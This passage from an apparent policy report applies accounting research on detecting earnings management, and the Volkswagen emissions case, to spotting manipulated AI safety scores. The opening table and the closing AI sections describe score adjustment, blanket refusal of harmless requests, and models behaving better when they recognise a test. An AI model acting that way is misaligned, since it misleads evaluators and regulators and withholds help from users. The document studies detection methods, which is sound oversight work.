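| Metric-driven behaviour change | Improve on the tested subjects | No better after narrow training; more refusals of every kind after blanket refusal | Large, but outside the score | Gain lasts while the developer still wants the score | Less harm where the tests looked, and less useful help or neglect elsewhere |
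| Score adjustment | Improve little or not at all | No change | Little or none for users | Gain disappears when someone else changes or runs the test | No matching change |
| Test-conditional behaviour | Improve if the model recognises the test | Improves only where the situation resembles a test | Often small | May persist without any reversal | Little or no improvement |

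## Company accounts: statistical models of managed earnings

Researchers looking for earnings management usually have only a company's published accounts. They can't see what the earnings would have been without manipulation, so they build a statistical model of a normal company and measure how far the real one departs from it. These models can show that a large group of companies probably managed their earnings, but they are much less reliable for a single company, which is what a regulator usually has to judge.

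### Predicting normal accruals

Much of this research builds on a model that the accounting scholar Jennifer Jones published in 1991. It predicts a company's normal accruals, the part of earnings that isn't cash flow, from the growth in its sales and the amount of property it owns. The textbook chapter *Earnings management* gives the formula as

normal accruals ÷ A = a × (1 ÷ A) + b × (change in sales ÷ A) + c × (property ÷ A)

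where A is the company's total assets at the start of the year, and property means land, buildings and equipment before any deduction for wear.

Dividing everything by A lets researchers compare large companies with small ones. The first term is a fixed sum of money, so it matters less the larger the company is. The second term allows for growth. A company with rising sales usually has more customers who haven't paid yet, which raises accruals, but it may also owe its suppliers more, which lowers them. The third term covers depreciation. Accountants deduct the wear on buildings and machines from earnings each year even though no cash leaves the company, so c is normally negative.

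Researchers estimate a, b and c by regression, which finds the values that best fit a set of accounts. Jones used accounts from each company's own earlier years, while many later studies use those of other companies in the same industry and year. Researchers treat the difference between actual and predicted accruals as discretionary.

Suppose a company starts the year with $100 million in assets and $40 million of property. Its sales rise from $110 million to $120 million. It reports earnings of $0.30 million and operating cash flow of $4.30 million, so its accruals are −$4.00 million. For typical coefficients, Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, gives averages over 416 groups of American companies, each group covering one industry in one year. His version of the Jones model adds a constant at the start. The company's normal accruals, as a share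 of its assets, are then

−0.0311 − 0.3269 × (1 ÷ 100) + 0.0490 × (10 ÷ 100) − 0.0600 × (40 ÷ 100) = −0.0535

or −$5.35 million. The actual figure is $1.35 million higher, and this difference is the company's discretionary accruals. If all of it came from manipulation, the company would otherwise have reported a loss of $1.05 million instead of a small profit.

The Jones model misses part of the manipulation when managers inflate sales, for example by recording next year's orders early, because the higher sales growth raises the model's estimate of normal accruals. In 1995, Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney proposed a modified version that subtracts the year's increase in unpaid customer bills from the increase in sales before estimating normal accruals. If the invented company's unpaid bills grew by $6 million, the second term uses $4 million of growth instead of $10 million. Normal accruals fall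 to −$5.64 million, and discretionary accruals rise to $1.64 million. The modified model in effect treats all growth in credit sales as suspicious, so it can mistake customers paying later than they used to for manipulation.

Neither figure is strong evidence against the company. In Roychowdhury's data, the Jones model explained an average of 28% of the variation in accruals between companies. The other 72% includes any manipulation, but also everything else the model leaves out, such as a large customer paying in January instead of December.

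### Looking for changes in the business itself

Accrual models miss real earnings management, such as cuts to research spending. To detect it, Roychowdhury modelled operating cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending. Discretionary spending covers research, advertising and general overheads such as staff training.

He expected managers to use three methods. They may offer discounts late in the year to bring in extra sales, which leaves less cash from each sale. They may cut discretionary spending. They may also make more goods than they can sell, which raises reported profit by spreading fixed costs over more units. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $1 million a year and sells 100,000 units. If it makes 100,000 units, each carries $10 of fixed cost, and the whole $1 million counts against this year's profit. If it makes 125,000, each carries $8, so only $0.8 million counts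 against this year's profit and the other $0.2 million is recorded in the value of unsold stock. Profit rises by $0.2 million, although the company has spent more cash to make the extra goods.

Roychowdhury defined production costs as the cost of goods sold plus the increase in inventory. Most bookkeeping tricks don't affect this measure. If managers delay writing off obsolete inventory, for example, the cost of goods sold is lower but recorded inventory is higher by the same amount, so the total doesn't change.

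For the invented company, assume that sales also grew by $5 million in the previous year. Roychowdhury's average coefficients give these normal amounts, again as shares of assets:

cash flow = 0.0308 − 1.1745 × (1 ÷ 100) + 0.0516 × (120 ÷ 100) + 0.0173 × (10 ÷ 100) = 0.0827

production costs = −0.1715 − 0.6969 × (1 ÷ 100) + 0.7874 × (120 ÷ 100) + 0.0404 × (10 ÷ 100) − 0.0147 × (5 ÷ 100) = 0.7697

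discretionary spending = 0.1524 + 2.7480 × (1 ÷ 100) + 0.1596 × (110 ÷ 100) = 0.3554

The formulas for cash flow and production costs use this year's sales ($120 million) and their growth ($10 million). The production cost formula also uses the previous year's growth. The formula for discretionary spending uses last year's sales ($110 million). If it used this year's sales, a company that had pushed up its sales would seem to spend too little on research even if it had cut nothing.

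| Measure ($m) | Normal | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accruals, Jones model | −5.35 | −4.00 | +1.35 |
| Accruals, modified Jones model | −5.64 | −4.00 | +1.64 |
| Operating cash flow | 8.27 | 4.30 | −3.97 |
| Production costs | 76.97 | 80.00 | +3.03 |
| Discretionary spending | 35.54 | 33.00 | −2.54 |

This is the pattern Roychowdhury expected from a company that manages its earnings. But a price war would also leave the company with less cash and higher production costs for its level of sales, and a company with a famous brand may need less advertising than its rivals. Cash flow is the hardest of the three to interpret, because discounts and overproduction lower it while cuts in spending raise it.

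Roychowdhury applied the method to 21,758 firm-years (one company's accounts for one year) between 1987 and 2001. He treated 503 as suspect because the company had reported a profit of less than 0.5% of its assets, just enough to avoid a loss. Compared with the rest, the suspect firm-years had discretionary spending lower by 5.9% of assets, cash flow lower by 2.0%, and production costs higher by 5.0%. The gap in discretionary spending shrank to 1.8% when he compared them only with firm-years in which the profit or loss was within 7.5% of assets, so more than two thirds of the apparent cut depended on the choice of comparison group.

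The production costs are better evidence, because they were higher for the suspects than for companies at any other level of profit near zero, including companies with losses. If hard times explained the suspects' costs, the companies with losses should have had abnormal costs at least as large.

### How often the models are wrong

Nobody knows which companies in an ordinary sample manipulated their accounts, so these models are hard to check. To get around this, Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney (1995) tested randomly chosen company accounts as if they were suspect. A test with a false-positive rate of 5% should flag about 5% of such accounts. They also added known amounts of fake accruals to see how often the models detected them. This measures power, the probability that a test detects manipulation that is present.

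*Earnings management* repeats the exercise with 1,000 American companies. At a nominal 5% level, the Jones model wrongly found inflated earnings in 7.8% of them and understated earnings in 9.4%. The rates for the modified model were 8.2% and 9.0%. The simplest model, which treats a company's average past accruals as normal, raised fewer false alarms, with rates of 5.0% and 4.7%.

Part of the excess probably comes from a statistical mistake. The regression chooses its coefficients to fit a company's earlier years, so its errors are smaller for those years than for a new year it has to predict. If researchers judge the new year's error against the earlier ones, an ordinary error can look significant. They can avoid this by running one regression on all the years together, with an extra variable that equals 1 in the suspect year and 0 in the others. The coefficient on this variable equals the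 company's discretionary accruals for that year, and its standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty, correctly accounts for the larger error expected when predicting a new year. The chapter demonstrates the correction on a single company but doesn't recalculate the false-positive rates, so the 7.8% and 9.4% figures are uncorrected.

Low power is a bigger problem. In the same replication, the tests mostly had well under a 50% chance of detecting planted manipulation when it was less than 10% of a company's assets. Real cases can be far smaller. Bausch and Lomb overstated its 1993 net income by at least $17.6 million, or 11%, but that was only about 0.7% of its roughly $2.5 billion in assets.

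False alarms become much more common when a company has had an unusually good or bad year. Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney found that every model they tested raised too many false alarms among such companies. This matters because researchers usually study companies that have just changed auditor, issued new shares or narrowly avoided a loss, and many of these have had unusual years.

Kothari, Leone and Wasley (2002), in *Performance Matched Discretionary Accrual Measures*, measured the problem and proposed a remedy. They drew 250 samples of 100 companies from various parts of the market and tested whether each sample's average discretionary accruals differed from zero. A sound test at the 5% level should flag between 2% and 8% of the samples. Among companies with weak operating cash flow, the Jones model flagged earnings as understated in 61.6% of samples and the modified model in 68.0%. Among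 companies with slow sales growth, the modification raised the rate from 33.6% to 70.4%.

Their remedy is performance matching. For each company, the researcher finds another in the same industry and year with the most similar return on assets, which is profit divided by assets, and subtracts the match's discretionary accruals from the company's own. If both companies had a bad year, its effect should roughly cancel out. When companies were matched on the same year's return, the Jones model's false alarm rate for understated earnings fell to close to 5% in most kinds of sample. The rate stayed high among large companies (16.8%) and those with strong cash flow (20.0%).

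Matching can change a study's conclusion. Earlier research had found that companies inflate their accruals before selling new shares. Kothari and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,561 share sales. Discretionary accruals in the year before the sale averaged 1.3% of assets without matching but 0.28% with it, a figure statistically indistinguishable from zero. Much of the apparent manipulation may have come from ordinary growth at successful companies.

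But subtracting the matched company's accruals also adds that company's noise, which makes the measure about 40% to 50% more variable. *How Test Power Impacts Research Relevance* (Feng, Shan and Taylor, 2017) reports that, in the final version of the Kothari study, matched tests detected earnings inflated by 2% of assets in 26.8% of cases, compared with 38.0% for the modified Jones model. Matching can also hide real manipulation if the matched company manages its earnings too.

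### Planted manipulation in British accounts

Few researchers have tested the accrual models and Roychowdhury's models on the same companies. *Detecting Earnings Management* tests both on 19,424 firm-years of London-listed companies from 1991 to 2018. The researchers drew random samples of 500 firm-years, added manipulation worth 0 to 10% of assets, and compared each sample with the remaining accounts.

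When manipulation equalled 2% of assets, the modified Jones model detected it 48% of the time, and when it equalled 5%, the model almost always detected it. Another accrual model, which also includes cash flow from the years before and after, detected the 2% manipulation 78% of the time.

Roychowdhury's models did much worse. The overproduction model raised an alarm 64% of the time when there was no planted manipulation, so its high detection rates mean very little. The discretionary spending model raised false alarms 53% of the time. Its alarm rate fell to 8% when planted manipulation reached 3% or 4% of assets, and rose to 95% at 10%. The rate probably fell because the model already had an error of about 3.5% of assets in the opposite direction, which moderate manipulation cancelled out.

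A company's past spending predicted its normal spending better than its industry and sales did. When the researchers added the company's discretionary spending from the previous year to the formula, power rose to 80% for manipulation of 1% of assets and to 100% for 2% or more, and the bias almost disappeared.

The British results for accruals look far better than those of Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney, whose tests detected manipulation of 5% of assets less than 30% of the time. The British study attributes this to its use of other companies in the same industry and year, but the size of the groups probably matters more, because Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney tested companies one at a time. In the British data, the discretionary accruals of individual firm-years had a standard deviation of 32% of assets, enough to hide any plausible manipulation by one company. Averaging over 500 firm-years reduces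 the typical error to about 1.4% of assets (32% divided by the square root of 500). If all 500 companies manipulated their accruals by 5% of assets, the effect would then be easy to see.

Real frauds are a harder test than planted ones. Jones, Krishnan and Melendrez (2007) examined 118 American companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had charged with fraud, including Enron, Tyco and Xerox. (Keith Jones is not the Jones of the Jones model.) Every company had overstated its income, so its discretionary accruals should have been positive. They were negative in 27% of the fraudulent years under the Jones model, and in 39% under a performance-matched version. In a regression that controlled for size, profitability and debt, Jones-type discretionary accruals did not distinguish the fraudulent companies from others, although total accruals did. A measure based on how well accruals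 match past, present and future cash flows worked better.

### What a flag is worth

Even a fairly accurate test can be wrong about most of the companies it flags if manipulation is rare. Suppose that 100 companies in 1,000 manipulate their earnings. A test with 30% power flags 30 of them, and with a false-positive rate of 5% it also flags 45 of the 900 honest companies. Only 30 of the 75 flagged companies, or 40%, are manipulators. At the 7.8% false-positive rate from the replication of the Jones model, the share is about 30%.

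| | 5% false-positive rate | 7.8% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulators flagged, of 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Honest companies flagged, of 900 | 45 | 70 |
| Probability that a flagged company is guilty | 40% | 30% |

A clean result is hardly more informative. At the 5% rate, 70 of the 925 companies that pass the test are manipulators. Passing therefore lowers the probability that a company manipulates its earnings from 10% to about 8%.

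Accrual models do worse at detecting outright fraud. Feng and colleagues assumed that between 1% and 4% of company accounts are fraudulent and set each model's cut-off to minimise the total cost of its mistakes. On average, the models still missed 84% of frauds and wrongly flagged 7% of honest accounts. If 2% of all accounts are fraudulent, fewer than one in 20 flagged accounts would be fraudulent.

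Feng and colleagues blame this partly on academic incentives. A researcher who publishes a false alarm may lose credibility, so most improvements to the models have reduced false positives but made the models less able to detect real manipulation. For an auditor, missing a fraud is worse than raising a false alarm, which a few more hours of work can often settle. For auditing, they found that a simple score based on warning signs, such as unusual changes in sales, stock and provisions for bad debts, missed only about a quarter of frauds.

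Likewise, a flag that is right 40% of the time is enough for a regulator to ask a company for more documents, but far too weak to justify a fine.

### Waiting for the reversal

Inflated accruals tend to reverse, so researchers can also look for accruals that are too high in one year and too low in a later one. Many innocent explanations for high accruals, such as steady growth, don't predict this fall.

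*Detecting Earnings Management* (Dechow, Hutton and colleagues, 2012), an American paper with the same main title as the British study, built this into its tests and raised their power by around 40%. If that is a proportional increase, a test with 30% power would reach 42%. In the example of 1,000 companies, the probability that a flagged company is guilty would rise from 40% to 48%.

The improvement depends on knowing roughly when the reversal will come. Feng and colleagues cite an objection by the accounting scholar Joseph Gerakos that this is difficult even in theory, and impossible for anyone monitoring companies in real time, because the reversal hasn't happened yet. A reversal also doesn't prove intent, because an honest mistake about bad debts reverses in the same way as a deliberate misstatement.

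Gerakos later used reversals for a different purpose. *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek, 2025) starts from the idea that both kinds of manipulation reduce later earnings, but through different channels. In the paper's example, a company normally earns $40 on sales of $100 and expenses of $60. In the second year, its sales drop to $90 for that year only, and its managers want to hide the fall.

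| Reported earnings ($) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 40 | 30 | 40 | 110 |
| Understate bad debts by 10 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 110 |
| Cut advertising by 10 | 40 | 40 | 25 | 105 |

If the managers understate bad debts, they have to record the missing $10 as an accrual expense in the third year, and total earnings are unchanged. If they cut advertising, the company loses $15 of cash sales in the third year and is $5 worse off overall. (The $15 is assumed, but the cut must lose the company some money if the original advertising budget was the best one.) A later fall in accruals therefore suggests accrual-based earnings management, while a later fall in cash flow suggests real earnings management.

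Gerakos and colleagues tested this on annual accounts from 1973 to 2022. They compared 3,268 suspect firm-years, in which earnings rose slightly without sales growth, with 19,597 firm-years in which earnings rose by a similar amount and sales grew. Each extra dollar of current earnings was associated with 13.8 cents less in earnings the following year in the suspect group than in the comparison group. About 7.9 cents of this difference came through cash flow and 5.8 cents through accruals, which suggests that the suspect firms had used both methods.

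The exact mix is much less certain. The paper's introduction gives it as 35% real and 65% accrual-based, but the detailed results put real earnings management at 70% in the combinations that match the data and 55% in the single best fit. The suspect companies also differ from the comparison group in sales growth by design. If profits at stagnant companies tend to fade anyway, part of the apparent reversal does not come from manipulation.

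The quarterly results are clearer. They compare companies that exactly met analysts' fourth-quarter forecasts, or beat them by one cent a share, with those that missed by one or two cents. In this comparison, the later fall came almost entirely through accruals, which makes sense because managers can still change an estimate when it is too late to change the business.

### Ball's objection

In 2013 the accounting scholar Ray Ball attacked the whole literature. According to Gerakos and colleagues' summary, he called the belief that earnings management is "rife" one of the most mistaken in accounting and argued that researchers sustain it by tolerating poor methods. Ball found many of the estimated amounts implausibly large. He also asked why auditors, who see a company's internal records and have strong reasons to look for manipulation, so rarely find what academics claim to detect from published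 accounts alone.

The size of the estimated manipulation is a problem. Feng and colleagues note that the average American company in the standard database earns about 4% of its assets in a year, so manipulation equal to 4% of assets would match its entire profit. Roychowdhury's first estimate of the shortfall in discretionary spending is even larger, at 5.9% of assets. Gerakos and colleagues cite two studies, from 2019 and 2024, that calculated how much manipulation the published patterns would require and concluded that deliberate distortion could not plausibly account for them.

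Defenders of the research reply that the executives who told Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal they would cut spending to meet an earnings target had little reason to invent this. They also argue that auditors' silence is weaker evidence against real earnings management than against false estimates, because a company breaks no accounting rule by postponing research. Roychowdhury points out that a review of SEC enforcement cases over overstated earnings lists none brought because of pricing, production or spending decisions.

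Gerakos and colleagues reply that if companies manage earnings through both accruals and real decisions, the total can look implausibly large even though each part is modest. In one of their calculations, adjustments with a standard deviation of 1.47% of assets split into 0.59% from accruals and 0.88% from real decisions. But they assume that managers always combine the two methods in the same proportion, so the calculation shows only that large totals are possible.

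Ball's objection is strongest against claims about how common earnings management is, since those claims rest on models with high false-positive rates in unusual samples. It is weaker against the claim that managers manage earnings at all, because the survey answers and the proven frauds support that claim without any statistical model.

### Which parts an AI regulator could use

None of these studies used AI data. An AI version of the Jones model would predict a normal safety score from facts such as a model's size, general ability and release date, and would treat any difference between the actual and predicted scores as suspicious. It would have a much weaker foundation than the original, because safety scores have no counterpart to the split between cash flow and accruals. A developer with a truly better training method would also be an extreme performer, and accounting models raise the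 most false alarms for extreme performers.

There are also too few developers for this kind of model. Roychowdhury left out any industry with fewer than 15 companies in a given year, while the EU's strictest duties may apply to only 5 to 15 providers. With so few, researchers can't average away the noise as they can with 500 company accounts. And if every developer dropped its most awkward test prompts, the practice would look normal in a model based on their scores. Running more prompts would reduce the random error in a score, but wouldn't show what score an honest developer would have reported.

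An inflated safety score may not reverse on its own, but a regulator could produce a similar effect by retesting the model. Nobody can rerun a company's 1993 financial year, but a developer can keep an old AI model unchanged, and an evaluator can test it a year later with new prompts. If the developer had trained on the original prompts or picked the easy ones, the score should drop. The regulator would choose the date of the retest, whereas accounting researchers have to guess when a reversal is due. Like any held-out test, a retest could miss blanket refusal and test-conditional behaviour.

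An evaluator looking for blanket refusal may be better placed than Roychowdhury, who had to estimate from sales how much a company should have spent on research. The evaluator can count refusals of harmless questions directly and compare the count with that of the developer's previous model. The British study had success using last year's spending, which suggests that comparing a developer with its own past could be more useful than comparing it with its competitors.

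The base-rate calculation doesn't depend on accounting, so it applies directly to AI. However, nobody knows what share of safety scores are managed, or how often any detection method would be right. Accounting researchers also lack a good figure for the share of earnings that are managed, but they learned a good deal about the accuracy of their statistical models by planting manipulation themselves and counting how often the models detected it. AI researchers can do the same, with closer control over the manipulation, because they can train a model to misbehave in a known way before they test it.

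## Before-and-after studies of new rules

A new rule gives researchers a date on which companies' incentives changed. If companies manage their figures differently after that date, the rule may be the reason. Accounting researchers have applied this idea most often to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in July 2002 after frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies, and they still disagree about what the Act did. Environmental economists have had more success with similar questions, mainly because they can measure pollution themselves instead of relying on what factories report. None of this research concerns AI. The AI mandates are so recent that a before-and-after study would have little data from after they took effect, but researchers can start collecting data for one now.

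### Company accounts before and after Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify personally that its accounts are correct. Managers must also assess the company's internal controls every year, and an outside auditor checks their assessment. Wilson (2006), in *The Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Earnings Management Behavior*, expected the Act to make accrual manipulation riskier, because executives faced more legal liability, auditors became more independent and the public paid more attention to aggressive accounting. These changes don't make it much riskier to manage earnings through real business decisions, such as postponing research, so managers might switch to that instead.

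Cohen and colleagues looked for such a switch in 87,217 firm-years from 8,157 American companies between 1987 and 2005. They separated the years before the big scandals (1987 to 1999) from the scandal years (2000 and 2001) and the years after the Act (2002 to 2005). For accruals, they used the modified Jones model. Because inflated accruals tend to reverse, they studied the size of discretionary accruals and ignored whether these raised or lowered earnings. Their estimates come to

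size of discretionary accruals = 0.053 + 0.003 × (year − 1987) + 0.027 in the scandal years − 0.015 after the Act

as a share of assets. That is 12.2% in 2001 and 8.3% in 2002. Most of the fall after the Act came from accruals that had raised earnings, which is what one would expect if managers had stopped inflating them.

For real earnings management, Cohen and colleagues combined Roychowdhury's measures of cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending into one index. They report that it rose significantly after the Act:

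index = −0.018 − 0.005 × (year − 1987) + 0.033 in the scandal years + 0.041 after the Act

However, the formula gives −0.055 for 2001 and −0.052 for 2002, almost no change. The index was higher after the Act only relative to its earlier downward trend, and most of that increase (0.033 of the 0.041) came in the scandal years, before the Act.

The index is also hard to interpret because it adds up the three measures, even though manipulation should raise production costs and lower discretionary spending. The separate measures are stronger evidence of the switch. After the Act, production costs were above trend by 3.2% of assets, and discretionary spending was below trend by 1.1% of assets.

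Cohen and colleagues then looked at three groups of "suspect" firm-years, in which companies had a particular reason to manage their earnings. In the first group, profit was less than 0.5% of assets. In the second, earnings rose by less than 0.5% of assets. In the third, earnings per share matched analysts' consensus forecast or beat it by no more than one cent.

| Suspect firm-years | Discretionary accruals before the Act | After | Real management index before the Act | After |
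|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just avoided a loss | 7.3% | 5.2% | −0.114 | 0.010 |
| Just matched or beat last year's earnings | 4.8% | 2.9% | −0.103 | 0.004 |
| Just met the analysts' forecast | 3.2% | 2.4% | −0.087 | −0.034 |

In all three groups, accruals fell and the index rose. (For the first group, the paper reports an index change of 0.214, but the figures in its columns give 0.124.) But Cohen and colleagues report that suspect firms scored lower on the index than other firms, both before and after the Act. These firms had the most reason to manipulate, so they should have scored higher if the index measured manipulation well.

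They also found that companies with larger discretionary accruals tended to score lower on the index, which they took as a sign that managers substitute one method for the other. Some of this relationship is arithmetic, because accruals are earnings minus cash flow. At a given level of earnings, a company with unusually high cash flow must have unusually low accruals.

Cohen and colleagues do not credit the Act with the changes. Investors, auditors and regulators became more vigilant after the scandals, and managers had watched executives at other companies face public disgrace. Stock options had also grown to as much as 45% of executives' total pay by 2001, and the jump in accruals during the scandal years disappeared once the researchers controlled for pay. The Act applied to nearly all listed American companies at once, so the researchers had no similar exempt companies for comparison.

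### Why later studies disagree

Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, repeated the study with different samples, definitions and statistical models, and extended it beyond 2005. They supported many of its conclusions but had mixed success in replicating it. Whether they found a fall in accrual-based management or a rise in real earnings management depended on some of these choices. They also found that substitution between the two methods weakened after the Act, when it should have been strongest according to the theory.

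*Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* (Espahbodi, Espahbodi and colleagues, 2021) covers 1996 to 2018 and reports that both kinds of earnings management fell in the first years after the Act. Real earnings management stayed lower, but accrual-based management later returned to its old level. The original study could not have found this return because it ended in 2005. The 2021 paper also cites a study by Kedia and colleagues, in which companies stopped copying each other's bad accounting practices between 2003 and 2005 but resumed between 2006 and 2008, possibly because they no longer feared the Act.

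The studies disagree about real earnings management because they estimate normal spending differently. Cohen and colleagues predicted it from a company's industry, size and sales. Espahbodi and colleagues added five predictors: the company's market value, previous profitability, market value relative to book value, future sales, and the previous year's figure for whatever they were predicting. When they removed these five, they again found an increase in real earnings management.

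Suppose a company spends $2 million less on research than its rivals every year. Under the first method, it looks like a manipulator every year, but under the second it looks normal because it spent the same amount the year before. The second method is right if the company needs less research, and the first is right if its managers cut useful research year after year. Espahbodi and colleagues accept that their method may overcorrect in this way.

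The tests on British accounts described earlier support the second method, since adding the previous year's spending made planted manipulation much easier to detect. But the researchers planted it in randomly chosen firm-years, so the tests are weak evidence about companies that cut spending every year. More generally, Gerakos and colleagues point out that when a study compares the two kinds of earnings management, the result depends partly on which kind it measures better. An apparent switch between them may therefore partly reflect differences in measurement quality.

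If the switch did happen, it probably hurt shareholders. *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* finds that the increase in real earnings management lowered companies' value and that investors were slow to notice, but that estimate assumes the increase happened. The best-supported finding is only that accrual-based management fell in the first few years after the Act, and even that decline may have been temporary and may have had other causes.

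### Too few small losses

Another method looks at how companies' earnings are spread around a target, which avoids the question of what is normal for each company. *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses* (Burgstahler and Dichev, 1997) found that unusually few American companies reported small losses and unusually many reported small profits. Similarly, unusually few reported earnings slightly below the previous year's, and unusually many reported earnings slightly above.

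*Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?* (Burgstahler and Chuk, 2015) explains how manipulation would produce this pattern. A company gains something by reporting a profit instead of a loss, such as better terms from its lenders, and it gains about the same whether it started $1 or $1 million short. Larger manipulations cost more, so managers find them worthwhile only up to some amount. Companies that fall short by less than this move just above zero, leaving unusually few companies just below zero and unusually many just above. The method captures manipulation through both bookkeeping and real business decisions, but cannot identify which companies manipulated their earnings.

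To test for a gap, researchers divide earnings by the company's size, sort the results into narrow intervals and compare each interval with its two neighbours. Chardonnens and Wallmeier, in a study discussed below, give the test statistic as

SD = (p − ½(q + r)) ÷ s

where p is the share of companies in the interval, q and r are the shares in the neighbouring intervals, and s is the standard error of the difference. With N companies in all,

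s = √[p(1 − p) + ¼(q + r)(1 − q − r)] ÷ √N

Suppose that 60 of 5,000 companies report the smallest losses, 100 report slightly larger losses, and 160 report the smallest profits. If the distribution were smooth, about 130 companies would report the smallest losses, which is the average of the other two groups. The difference between the actual and expected shares, divided by its standard error, is (0.012 − 0.026) ÷ 0.0022, or about −6.4. That is much too far from zero to be due to chance.

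The 160 probably includes companies that manipulated their way out of the middle interval, so 130 overestimates what honest reporting would produce. The statistic also grows with the number of companies even if the gap stays the same size, so it is a poor way to compare years. Some later studies therefore fit a smooth curve to the distribution around zero and report the percentage of companies missing from an interval.

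### Does a gap prove manipulation?

Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *The Shapes of the Frequency Distributions of Earnings Metrics Are Not Evidence Ipso Facto*, argue that researchers may create the gap through the way they scale earnings and select companies. For example, investors value companies with losses differently from those with profits, so dividing earnings by market value can move small losses and small profits by different amounts. Durtschi and Easton's follow-up (2009) gives further evidence that the gap probably has causes other than manipulation.

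Burgstahler and Chuk reply that the critics missed the gap because of their methods. The critics had used intervals of the same dollar width for all companies, but the typical company had a market value of about $2 billion in the largest quarter of the sample and $7.5 million in the smallest, so an interval that suits one group is useless for the other. When Burgstahler and Chuk adjusted the width for company size, they found a significant gap in the three larger quarters without dividing earnings by anything. They also point to studies that found gaps in earnings measures that managers have reason to manage, but not in closely related measures that they don't.

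This is a good answer to the claim that scaling creates the gap, but it doesn't show how companies got above zero. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003), in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, tested whether companies with small profits had higher discretionary accruals than those with small losses, as would be expected if managers had used accruals to avoid a loss. Discretionary accruals were about the same in both groups. The gap also remained among companies whose discretionary accruals had lowered their earnings. The researchers acknowledge that their accrual model may have been too weak to detect a difference, although it explained about twice as much of the variation in accruals as the modified Jones model.

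Another explanation is especially relevant to safety scores. A clear goal such as avoiding a loss may make employees work harder, so some companies that report a small profit may have earned it. Similarly, a developer might improve its model until the model passes a test and then stop, which would leave its score just inside the limit without any manipulation.

### The disappearing gap

If Sarbanes-Oxley reduced earnings management, the gap at zero in the distribution of reported earnings should have shrunk after 2002. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that the gap disappeared soon after the Act and had not returned. This also seemed to count against Durtschi and Easton's view that scaling and selection caused the gap, since those effects had not disappeared in 2002.

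Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier (2022), in *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity*, noticed that the sample of companies had changed. During the dotcom boom, many companies with almost no sales joined the stock market. Their losses were often small compared with their very high market values, so they filled the gap just below zero. The researchers removed companies with sales under $2 million and recalculated the gap for each year. The table compares the number of small losses with the number a smooth curve predicts, for losses of up to 0.5% and up to 1.5% of market value.

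| Year | Losses up to 0.5% | Losses up to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | −68% | −47% |
| 1997 | −39% | −33% |
| 1999 | −25% | −11% |
| 2002 | −41% | −23% |
| 2003 | −19% | +1% |
| 2004 | −9% | −11% |
| 2010 | −41% | −8% |
| 2019 | +29% | −5% |

The wider interval shows a sudden drop between 2002 and 2003. But the gap was as small in 1999, three years before the Act, as it was in 2004. Chardonnens and colleagues conclude that the gap declined gradually and that the Act did not cause the decline. They suggest that changes to the New York Stock Exchange's listing rules may have contributed. Before 1995, a listing requirement gave companies a strong reason to report a profit. The exchange relaxed this requirement in 1995 and again in 1999.

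Chardonnens and Wallmeier (2024), in *Kinked accounting?*, added a European comparison group, using 65,052 American and 50,625 European firm-years from similar industries. They found that the gap faded in the United States but stayed about the same in Europe, so the American decline was not part of a worldwide trend. The gap in Europe didn't shrink even after the European Union introduced similar auditing rules, which member states had to adopt by 2008, and tightened them in 2016. Another study they cite found that the gap didn't disappear in Japan after the country adopted its own version of the Act.

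Either the foreign rules were too weak, or something other than rules of this kind closed the gap in the United States. The first explanation is possible, since the European rules put less weight on executives' personal responsibility. But the second fits better with the early start of the American decline.

### Which AI thresholds could researchers use?

A clustering test needs a threshold that researchers know, that matters to developers, and that developers cannot move. It also needs many results close to that threshold. Little in current AI law meets all four conditions.

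The clearest numerical limits in the laws determine who has to comply, such as California's limits on revenue and computing. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. An unusually large number of models just below one of these limits would suggest that developers were avoiding the law, but would not show how they manage their test results. Developers also rarely publish exactly how much computing they used, and outside estimates are too rough to count the models in a narrow range below a limit.

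The thresholds in developers' frameworks are closer to what researchers need, especially the measurable risk tiers that the EU code requires. However, each developer writes its own thresholds and, at least in California, can revise them. A developer whose model would fail can raise the limit instead of improving the score. Researchers would then find no cluster of results just inside the old limit, even though the developer had responded to it.

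The previous model's score may work better. Once published, it is hard to change, and developers presumably dislike announcing that a new model is less safe than the last one. If they manage their results, they would probably report many tiny improvements and few tiny declines. But detecting this pattern would take a lot of data. Suppose each narrow interval would normally contain 5% of all the changes in scores, and developers turn half of the smallest declines into small improvements. By the formula above, researchers would need about 290 independent scores for an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% false-positive rate. Fifteen developers could produce that many within a few releases if each published ten or more safety scores with each one, but scores for the same model tend to rise and fall together, so researchers would need more than 290.

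Nobody seems to have run this test on AI safety scores. Even a clear result would not show whether developers had adjusted the scores or worked harder on models that were about to fall short.

### Volkswagen on the road

The accounting disputes have lasted so long partly because no one can observe a company's true earnings, whereas researchers can sometimes measure pollution directly.

American regulators used to test new cars mainly in laboratories, where a car ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars, a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and measured their exhaust on the road. They drove the Passat about 4,000 kilometres along the West Coast. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in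 the United States*. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times, depending on the route. Both had passed in the laboratory. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so ordinary driving could not explain why the Volkswagens exceeded it by so much.

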